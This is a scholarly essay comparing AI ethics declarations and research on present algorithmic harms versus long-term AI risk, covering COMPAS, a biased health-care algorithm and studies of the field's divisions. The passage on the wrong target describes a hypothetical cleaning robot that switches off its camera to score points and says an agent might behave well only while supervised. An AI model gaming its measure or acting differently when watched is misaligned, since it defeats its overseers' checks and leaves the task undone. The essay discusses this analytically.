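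That point supports Raso's main argument that the declaration treats harm as something in the future. Raso thinks the workshops relied on abstract hypotheticals instead of existing tools, such as those for risk assessment. This is only partly fair, since participants discussed probation and predictive policing in some detail. But they discussed a fictional defendant in 2025 instead of Zilly, whose case ProPublica had published two years earlier. By "future", Raso means the next few years of ordinary government software, so a document can neglect present harm by looking ahead even if it ignores superintelligence.

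The equity principle prohibits discrimination based on ethnic and sexual differences. Raso misreads the principle, writing that hierarchies based on race and gender appear acceptable under it because the next clause, on domination, mentions only power, wealth and knowledge. The phrase "sentient beings", which Raso connects to longtermism and to debates about rights for machines, more likely refers to animals, since the draft's preamble refers to sentient beings "human or non-human" and the final text elsewhere mentions non-human animals.

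Raso points out that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that it was not binding, and compared it to the Helsinki Declaration on medical research. According to Innovating Canada, Catherine Régis, a law professor who helped write the declaration, said that the framework "must evolve with binding norms", with possible penalties for breaking them. This would address the lack of enforcement only if legislators adopted such norms.

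People have continued to use the text. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) invited all citizens to sign it, and the Montréal Declaration website still accepts signatures and offers the text in ten languages. Quebec's chief scientist has promoted the declaration, according to Raso. Obvia (2025), a research observatory in Quebec, organized an ethics guide for practitioners around the ten principles. This is good evidence that people still find the principles useful for thinking about AI, though evidence that a company or public agency changed a system because of them would be stronger.

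### The four questions applied to the Montreal Declaration

The preamble comes close to naming a common cause of the problems with deployed algorithms and future agents. It describes the "first danger" of AI as the illusion that people can master the future through calculation, and adds that numbers cannot determine what has moral value. A judge who lets a risk score settle a sentence makes this mistake, as does a designer who believes that a robot's reward function fully captures what people want from it. The preamble applies this idea only to governing society by algorithm, but the idea would extend to agents with little rewriting.

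The Montreal Declaration's best requirement for both deployed algorithms and future agents is the clause on verifying what people programmed AI for and what they use it for. Comparing the two would have exposed Wisconsin's use of COMPAS for sentencing, which it was not designed for. The same comparison would reveal some kinds of reward hacking in an agent.

The Montreal Declaration gives the clearest rule on openness and caution of the five documents. Authorities can always inspect an algorithm's code, but the public may lose access if misuse would be dangerous. An auditor who found discrimination in a hazardous system could therefore report it without publishing the details. The rule is weaker for unlikely catastrophes, because the prudence principle recommends restricting an algorithm only when harmful misuse is highly probable. A laboratory could publish a method with a 1 percent chance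 of enabling a disaster. Under the Asilomar principle on expected impact, it should also consider how large the disaster would be.

The Montreal Declaration has no separate section on advanced agents. Its rule on public code makes an exception for code that would be dangerous if misused, so the rule depends on the same concern as the clauses on misuse. But both principles already apply to the software that courts and hospitals use.

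## Arguments for and against treating the two sets of concerns together

The Montreal Declaration is clearer partly because it leaves out superintelligence. Some critics think all AI policy discussions should leave it out, because fear of future machines distracts from the people existing systems already harm. Other scholars have proposed ways to address present harms and future machines together.

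### The charge of distraction

Crawford and Calo (2016) made this charge in their *Nature* article on the White House report, whose workshops they had helped organise. They described three usual responses to ethical concerns. Companies fixed problems after the public complained, as Google did with its photo labels. Designers asked likely users about their values, but often assumed someone would build the system anyway. Commentators discussed thought experiments, such as a machine that takes over the world or a driverless car that has to choose whom to kill.

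Crawford and Calo wanted a fourth response, "social-systems analysis", which would follow a system's effects on everyone at each stage from conception to regulation. One of their examples was software used in Chicago to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the software made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. Researchers doing a social-systems analysis would examine the history behind the police data and ask residents about it. They would also ask whether the police used similar software to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

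They did not set out the distraction argument step by step, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Money, expertise and attention for the risks of AI are limited.
2. Fears about superintelligence take up a large share of them.
3. Much of that share would otherwise go to the harms of deployed algorithms.
4. Those harms deserve it more, because they are already happening.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, pointed out in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that people who worry about the far future mostly compare advanced AI with nuclear war or global warming, not with biased software. If Elon Musk had not worried about superintelligence, he might have given his $10 million to work on another distant risk rather than to audits of bail scores. The premise is more plausible for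 legislators, who have little time for AI of any kind, and for machine-learning researchers, who could work on either problem.

The fourth premise also has critics. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. A reply, *Big bang, low bar*, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be for people to safely ignore it. This principle justifies giving superintelligence some attention but doesn't determine how much, so critics can accept it and still think the subject gets too much.

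*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted investment in AI, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It presents this as a simpler explanation than the one critics often give, that talk of extinction caused the hype and investment. The paper accepts that such talk could still be a distraction in some cases. Technology executives might resist regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves, or someone might discuss only imaginary future systems and explicitly play down current harms. If so, the danger depends on how people talk about future AI, and a policy document could avoid it by including separate, firm rules for present harms.

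Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the goal of general AI itself. They coined the term TESCREAL for a loose group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves) and longtermism. Their paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, examines how general AI became a dominant goal and traces the ideals behind it to eugenics. Someone who accepts this account could oppose joint documents even if the two sets of concerns did not compete for attention, because a principle on safe superintelligence makes building it seem normal.

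Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. An idea's origin also does not determine whether it is true. Nate Soares of MIRI worried that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal, a concern that does not depend on any view about enhancing people. Gebru and Torres's argument is stronger against companies that choose to build general AI than against researchers who study what could go wrong if those companies succeed.

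### An experimental test

Researchers can test the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain. The third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States. Nobody could take part in more than one.

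In each study, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, a second group read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

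The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms. If those headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the effects should be negative. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The researchers adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
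|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

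Only one of the seven effects is negative. It is fairly small, at less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold after adjustment. The larger third study did not reproduce it. The headlines did change people's views of existential risk, which they would have to do to distract anyone. On the five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Even so, people in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

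This is good evidence that individual readers aren't distracted, at least right after reading a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, which have to divide limited money between the two kinds of risk, whereas participants could rate both highly. The researchers also asked for some rankings, which force a choice, but the effects they report are for ratings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which is a more cautious conclusion than the article's title.

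*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Crawford and Calo's complaint was mostly about institutions, since they addressed researchers and asked governments, foundations and companies to fund different work.

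People who worry about extinction have a practical reason to discuss present harms as well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Public concern rises more when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction move few people to act, they are unlikely to draw many away from other causes. But the researchers do not mention discrimination by courts or employers among the harms, so a campaign that followed their advice could still ignore it.

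### Reconciling the two factions

A few days before the White House report appeared, Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people did not have to choose between short-term and long-term threats, because some actions address both. The 2018 paper develops this argument into a plan for reconciling "presentists" with "futurists".

Baum thought the two factions disagreed for deep reasons. Many futurists begin with the principle that all human lives count equally, add that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and then look for whatever could affect those people most. Presentists prefer problems they can observe and systems they can test. Baum found it ironic that the same principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias can also lead futurists to neglect it, since a biased score today may have little effect on the distant future.

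Since neither side was likely to convert the other, Baum proposed a different dividing line. "Societalists" want AI to benefit society, while "intellectualists" want to develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who are both societalists could work together on three things:

- **Social norms.** If more researchers feel responsible for the effects of their work, they may still feel responsible when today's distant technology arrives.
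- **Technical research.** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes problems that matter for both current and future systems.
- **Policy.** Governments that deal with current AI will hire people who understand it and gain experience that they can use later.

Baum's plan does not account well for commercial motives. A company that sells a discriminatory hiring filter may care about neither intellectual merit nor society, and persuading academics to become societalists would not stop it. Like the White House's argument that the same policies were right whether or not the fears were justified, the plan works only where the two sides want the same things. It offers no way to divide a budget between them. Baum answers that disagreement about which effects matter most is ordinary politics, and that each side still gains if more people care about the effects of AI.

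The policy proposals also show how hard it is to write a rule that lasts. To keep up with changing technology, Baum suggests general wording such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". That rule could stay in force for a long time, but it would not settle the COMPAS dispute. Employing experts in government is a better suggestion, because they can apply new rules as systems change.

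*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) also called the division into two camps a mistake and gave each side a reason to pay attention to the other. People who worry about the long term should care about today's research, policies and collaborations because these could strongly affect what happens later. People who work on current problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

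Suppose a government sets up an office to inspect software that screens job applicants. If the office can demand data and take a product off the market, it will already have those powers when companies begin selling more capable agents. But its inspectors may have learned only to compare error rates between groups, and could approve an agent that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. Early institutions help most with long-term concerns if their founders expect the technology to change, and the forecasts that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommend could help them anticipate those changes.

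### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused some of the trouble. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four distinctions that people had been combining. Each is a matter of degree, and court risk scores such as COMPAS fall at different points on the four.

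| Dimension | What varies | Where court risk scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced the AI is | Very simple, even for 2016 |
| Impacts | How far into the future the effects reach | Immediate for a defendant in jail, but possibly lasting for decades if detention costs people their jobs and new arrests feed later scores |
| Certainty | How well people understand the effects | Well documented for errors in Broward County; speculative for inequality fifty years from now |
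| Extremity | How large the effects are | Severe for a defendant and large across a country, but no threat to humanity's survival |

Someone studying whether risk scores will make inequality permanent is doing long-term research on a near-term technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such questions because they belong to neither camp, and they placed most of their own work there. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* makes a similar case for studying the "mid-term", and warns against focusing only on scenarios in which human-level AI arrives suddenly.

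The labels also led people to argue about different questions. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the actual disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now. Andrew Ng's comparison of such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars was also about whether anyone could work on the problem productively.

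Better terms cannot settle every dispute. Two researchers could agree on where to place risk scores in all four rows and still fund different projects, because one of them prioritizes the worst-off people alive today. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that wanting to work on extreme risks often conflicts with wanting to work on well-understood ones, and that this conflict may be a central reason for the division. They ask researchers to state such assumptions openly, which would at least let people argue about what they actually disagree on.

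A more recent survey suggests that two camps are too few to describe what experts worry about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 percent, the centralisation of power by 23.5 percent and disinformation by 22.1 percent. An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so even the most common concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. Both current and much more capable AI could contribute to the leading concerns, so they do not belong clearly to either camp. But because the question stopped at 2030, the survey did not measure how much the experts worried about later decades.

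### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) doubted that people needed to settle these disagreements before acting. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it is associated with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For example, three judges might agree that a city may not ban a newspaper. One thinks free speech protects democracy, another thinks people have a right to express themselves, and the third is following earlier cases. They can decide the case without agreeing on whose reason is right. Stix and Maas mentioned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a larger example.

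An agreement to work together despite a disagreement makes sense when people are unlikely to settle the disagreement soon and share an urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas thought AI policy met both conditions. They also argued that a divided group has less influence. In 2003, a public quarrel between two prominent scientists made nanotechnology look like a field with two irreconcilable sides. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. A few historical cases cannot prove that unity caused the success, but they make it plausible.

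The paper proposes four areas for agreement on AI:

- **Publication of research.** Some people fear fraud and misinformation, and others fear the open development of dangerous advanced AI. Both could support a review for possible misuse before publication.
- **Military uses.** Campaigners with short-term and long-term concerns had already worked together on regulating these.
- **Public debate.** A society that cannot tell true reports from false ones will handle any AI problem badly.
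- **Surveillance and manipulation.** One side wants to protect privacy and free choice now. The other fears that a future government could use such tools to fix its own values permanently.

Stix and Maas also describe the weaknesses of their proposal. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also end a debate that would have led to a better policy. And people may agree only on a vague principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", when they need a certification scheme with specified tests. The Partnership on AI's tenets have this last problem.

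One weakness of agreeing on a policy but not on its purpose is that the two sides have no shared basis for deciding disputed cases. For example, both sides might support a rule that laboratories must review research for misuse before publication, and a laboratory might then use the rule to withhold a hiring model's training data. Researchers who want to test the model for discrimination need that data, while people worried about dangerous systems may prefer to keep it private. Such an agreement can set a common requirement for deployed algorithms and future agents, but it needs a separate rule for resolving conflicts.

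### Many smaller harms and one catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, proposed that present harms could help cause a future existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People usually imagine such a catastrophe as a single event. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system that has to make as many paperclips as possible removes the people who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive type of risk. In the accumulative type, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived.

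Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story, set in 2040, about a catastrophe that happens without superintelligence. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are open to attack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse, people riot, nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts become wars.

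Invented figures show why small harms might matter so much. Suppose society has five independent protections against collapse, such as a working power grid and a trusted government, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing in a crisis. The chance that all five fail is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. If years of disruption raise each chance to 30 percent, the result is $0.3^5 = 0.00243$, or about one in 400. Each protection is three times as likely to fail, but total failure is 243 times as likely. If one failure can also cause another, as in Kasirzadeh's story, the danger is greater still.

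In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggested ways existing AI systems could worsen other known threats to humanity. Kasirzadeh later added that the harms from these systems could themselves build up and become an existential threat.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted trade. The pandemic shows that a local problem can become global, but most of the disrupted systems recovered, so it does not show that a collapse could be permanent. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many disruptions would interact. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and wants researchers to simulate the interactions and look for early warning signs.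 Until they do, the story shows only that such a collapse is conceivable. The paper gives no estimate of how likely it is.

The link to fairness is also weak. Kasirzadeh's story includes discriminatory profiling among the harms of 2040 but does not explain how it makes the collapse worse. One possible reason is that people whom police software has treated unfairly may be less willing to trust the authorities in an emergency. Even then, the argument gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to oppose discrimination only insofar as it weakens society. A wrongly detained defendant has a legitimate complaint even if the detention does not make civilisation more fragile.

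Kasirzadeh's advice for governments is more useful than the story. Specialised bodies would watch for harm in their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when looking for risks to the whole banking system. A central body would oversee the most advanced AI. An agency that monitors hiring software would then have a reason to talk to one that monitors powerful agents. None of the five documents required such contact.

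### One possible common cause: the wrong target

A health-care algorithm is a good test of whether deployed algorithms and future agents fail for the same reason. American hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to find patients with complex needs, then give them extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a widely used one with records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for extra help if they scored above the 97th percentile.

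The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them for the same level of illness. Around the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

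The averages for all patients make the cause easier to see:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care per year | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Cost per illness | About $6,280 | About $4,440 |

Black patients cost slightly more overall than white patients because they were much sicker, but hospitals and insurers spent about 29 percent less on each of their illnesses. At the white patients' rate, the average Black patient's care would have cost about $11,900, $3,500 more than it did. This comparison is rough, since some illnesses cost more to treat than others, but it shows how an accurate prediction of cost can underestimate need.

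Now suppose the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* earns one point for every minute in which its camera shows no mess. In a one-hour shift, it could clean for 40 minutes and then earn 20 points. If it switched off the camera at the start, it would earn 60 points and leave the office dirty. In both cases, what the system measures equals what people want plus some gap:

$$\text{measure} = \text{target} + \text{gap}$$

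The gap is about −$3,500 for the average Black patient. It is zero for the honest robot, which earns all 20 of its points for minutes when the office is clean, and 60 points for the robot that cheats. A system that maximises the measure will select a large gap as readily as a real success. The same check would reveal both problems. Someone has to examine the target separately, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with diagnoses and laboratory results, and as a supervisor could by walking through the office.

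The robot and the algorithm are less alike in whom they harm. The robot fails everyone who uses the office, including its owner, so they would all welcome a better measure. The algorithm harms Black patients in particular. Correcting the error is clearly right if the aim is to help the sickest people, but if the number of places stays the same, selecting more Black patients means selecting fewer white patients, some of whom are also ill.

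The two cases also differ in whether the people who chose the wrong target suffer from it. The robot's designer gets a dirty office and so has good reason to correct the mistake, whereas the developers who chose cost as the measure did not lose their own medical care. Insurers might even prefer to predict cost, since reducing it is one purpose of the programme, so for them it may have been nearly the right target. Calling a deployed algorithm "misaligned" is therefore incomplete without specifying whose aims it fails to serve.

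The most important difference for long-term safety is whether the system acts to stop its target from being changed. The health-care algorithm only produces a score, so it will not interfere if developers retrain it to predict illness, although the company that sells it might. The robot earns 40 more points an hour with its camera off than by cleaning. An agent capable enough to understand this would have a reason to keep the camera off, or to clean properly only while a supervisor was watching, so checking the target would no longer be enough.

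Some deployed algorithms differ from the robot in fewer of these ways. Crawford and Calo describe a system that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk and would have sent them home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had sent these patients straight to intensive care, so few of them appeared in the records of people who later needed more treatment. The developers had chosen a sensible target, and nobody stood to gain from the error. The hospital and its patients both wanted it fixed, as the robot's owner would, so safety engineers could treat it much like the robot's mistakes. With the cost algorithm, someone also had to decide whose interests it should serve.

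## How far guidelines, research and later declarations joined the two

If unfair algorithms and unsafe agents sometimes fail for the same reason, other guideline writers and researchers might have noticed the connection too. There were many guidelines in which they could have mentioned it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI by April 2019, 88 percent of them published after 2016.

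### General AI in the surveys of guidelines

Several teams surveyed these documents, but few included general AI among the topics they counted. One exception was *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), which searched 27 proposals for ten topics, one of which was general AI and superintelligence. Of the proposals, 13 came from universities, non-profits and similar bodies, 4 from governments and 10 from companies.

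Each topic had a list of keywords. For general AI, the list was little more than "AGI" and "superintelligence". The researchers expanded the lists with word2vec, software that represents words as numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Starting from "fairness", for example, they added "fair" and "unfair". A proposal counted as covering a topic if any word on that topic's list appeared in it even once.

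Most of the 27 proposals did not cover general AI, so only a minority could have combined it with fairness. Only one covered all ten topics. Zeng and his co-authors thought leaving out general AI was a mistake and recommended long-term planning for it.

The method is generous in counting the Asilomar principles as covering fairness, since they use the word "fair" only once. It is stricter about general AI, because a principle about people losing control of AI would count only as "safety" unless it contained one of the words for general AI. The sample also leaves out the White House report and includes only the General Principles from the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*. This excludes IEEE's chapter on general AI, which was the longest discussion of the subject in any of the five documents.

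Jobin and colleagues read their documents instead of searching for keywords. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then sorted the tags into groups. Of 3,457 tags, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, which the researchers grouped under eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. All five documents are in the sample. They account for seven of the 84 entries if one includes the White House's research plan and counts two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* separately.

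None of the eleven headings is about general AI or existential risk. The table shows where six passages would probably fall under the two schemes, based on the schemes' keywords and codes.

| Passage | Zeng and colleagues | Jobin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal: AI must not create or reproduce discrimination | Fairness | Justice and fairness |
| Partnership on AI, tenet 7: understandable systems | Transparency | Transparency |
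| Asilomar 10: value alignment | Humanity | Beneficence (doing good) |
| Asilomar 17: people who control very advanced AI respect civic processes | No clear match | Non-maleficence |
| Asilomar 22: strict controls on self-improving AI | Safety | Non-maleficence |
| Asilomar 23: superintelligence for the common good | General AI; humanity | Beneficence |

The right-hand column gives no sign that anyone had written about superintelligence, so the absence of a heading is poor evidence that long-term concerns were rare. The harms that the researchers recorded under non-maleficence are better evidence. In the documents, harm mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. The less common harms included loss of trust, loss of skills and damage to infrastructure, but not loss of control over AI.

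Both teams also found that people could use the same word but want different things. Zeng and colleagues noticed that some proposals called for transparency to make decisions fair, and others to make systems traceable and controllable. They credited the Asilomar list with separating these meanings, as judicial transparency and failure transparency, while most other proposals chose one or mixed them up. Even "race" had two meanings, competition between developers in the Asilomar principles and a ground for discrimination in a trade-union federation's list.

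Jobin and colleagues found no agreement on which principles should come first or how to resolve conflicts between them. In one of their examples, fairness conflicts with privacy because developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but people who control their own data may refuse to supply it. Given that lack of agreement across 84 documents, it is less surprising that the five documents did so little to rank present harms against future ones.

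The other surveys add less on this point. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted 47 principles into themes. According to Fjeld and Nagy's announcement, there were eight themes, drawn from 36 prominent documents. They included privacy, accountability and safety, but not general AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) examined overlaps and omissions in the guidelines and how far they were put into practice. Corrêa and colleagues later reviewed 200 guidelines.

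Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls had used a much smaller sample of six "high-profile" documents, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022). Four of them were the Asilomar principles, the Partnership's tenets, the Montreal Declaration and IEEE's General Principles. Floridi and Cowls reduced the six to the four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) plus "explicability". These principles are broad enough to cover both a bail score and a superintelligent agent, but they don't show which one a document's writers had in mind.

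### What the statements shared, according to their critics

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark focused more on the assumptions behind statements on ethical AI than on how often words appeared in them. They argued that the statements used the language of critics but fitted it into a narrow view, in which technology was coming whatever people wanted and experts would make it ethical by designing it better. The statements hardly discussed whether anyone should build a particular system.

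This criticism applies to both sets of concerns. A statement can treat a biased bail score as a design fault without addressing whether courts should score defendants at all. It can also treat superintelligence as something to build safely without addressing whether to build it, as the Asilomar list did when it allowed superintelligence for the right purpose. If Greene, Hoffmann and Stark are right, the two halves of such a document may share an unstated assumption, though the document contains no argument connecting them.

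The Montreal Declaration fits the criticism less well, since it bans some uses outright.

Jobin and colleagues took the suspicion seriously, citing Greene, Hoffmann and Stark's worry that companies use principles to turn social problems into technical ones, and another critic's worry that companies use them to avoid regulation. But they also thought the guidelines were a starting point, and wanted people to move from writing principles to applying them. Zeng and colleagues were more hopeful. They thought that no list was complete, that each had a different emphasis, and that people should link the lists instead of choosing one.

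Linking lists of principles would help someone who had forgotten a subject, but it would do little to resolve conflicts between the lists. A laboratory that reads one list favouring openness and another favouring caution still has to decide whether to publish. The case for principles is stronger when people can hold an organisation to them. Access Now used the Partnership's commitments in roughly this way before it resigned, though without much success.

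### Two documents of 2018 that kept to one concern

Some groups did not try to combine the two sets of concerns. Access Now and Amnesty International issued the Toronto Declaration in 2018, and its subtitle limits it to "the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems". Amnesty had joined the Partnership on AI the year before, so it was also supporting a document that covered almost everything.

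Jobin and colleagues coded the Toronto Declaration as asking for audits, disclosure of where AI is used, and redress when a system harms someone. The declaration also calls on governments to act. This is more useful to a defendant with a COMPAS score than a promise that AI will benefit as many people as possible, because it identifies a wrong they can complain about and someone they can complain to.

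The OpenAI Charter, also from 2018, is about general AI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It commits OpenAI to making sure that everyone benefits from such systems. Jobin and colleagues picked out its promises to minimise conflicts of interest and avoid concentrating power. Its most striking promise is that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building general AI first.

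The Asilomar principle on avoiding a race says only that teams should "actively cooperate". The OpenAI Charter is more specific. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it if the rival shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met those conditions. The Charter does not mention bias or discrimination.

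Neither document listed two subjects side by side, and both were more specific than most of the combined documents. So was the Montreal Declaration after dropping superintelligence. Writing about one kind of system seems to make it easier to say what somebody must do, though three documents are too few to prove this, and IEEE's long guide was specific about both subjects in separate chapters.

### Who writes papers with whom

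Policy documents are short, so a committee may leave out connections its members know about, while research papers have more room to include them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) looked at whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together.

The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search with 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms cut these to 11,831, and a language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that matched terms from only one list counted as "pure" safety (2,874) or "pure" ethics (2,959), and the 609 that matched both counted as mixed. The study labelled each author based on all their papers taken together.

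Roytburg and Miller limited their study of links between people to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Their main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors.

It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but the arithmetic explains why. Let SS be the number of collaborations between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors, and SE the number between one of each. The figures for the two fields give

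$$\frac{SS}{SS+SE}=0.735 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{EE}{EE+SE}=0.682$$

so SS is about 2.77 times SE, and EE about 2.14 times SE. The overall share is then

$$\frac{2.77+2.14}{2.77+2.14+1}\approx 0.831$$

A cross-field collaboration is counted in both fields but only once in the total. The sum matches the total only if every collaboration belongs to one of those three types, so mixed authors cannot be a separate group. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 percent, were mixed. Roytburg and Miller must either have left these authors' collaborations out or counted each of them on one side.

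The division is still real. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had paired up at random, about 51 percent of their collaborations would have stayed within one field, compared with the reported "over 80 percent." But that figure does not cover everything these researchers did, and half of the people who published more than once had used the vocabulary of both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how much depends on a few connecting authors. They took pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author and traced the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of these chains. (The abstract gives this as a finding about papers, but the results are for authors.)

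Most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 5 percent of authors were still on 86.4 percent of the chains. Some people write papers with a great many others, and any chain is likely to run through them. A better sign that these people connect the fields is that the share of collaborations within one field rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent when they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the data.

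The distances between authors tell a mixed story too:

| Pairs connected by a chain of | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps or fewer | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps or fewer | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps or fewer | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the field labels had been assigned at random, 21.5 percent of the mixed pairs would have been within five steps of each other, so the fields are further apart than expected by chance. But an ethics author was more likely to be connected within five steps to a given safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered among many small groups, and some of the apparent gap between the two fields is distance among ethics researchers.

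Co-authorship is good evidence of who works together, but weaker evidence of whether they share ideas. A safety researcher could read how Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the flaw in the health-care algorithm, use the same check on an agent's reward, and never meet any of them. Conversely, a paper with 20 authors might contain a section on bias by one team and another on misuse by a different team, and all 20 would count as collaborators. IEEE's committees similarly wrote separate sections of one document.

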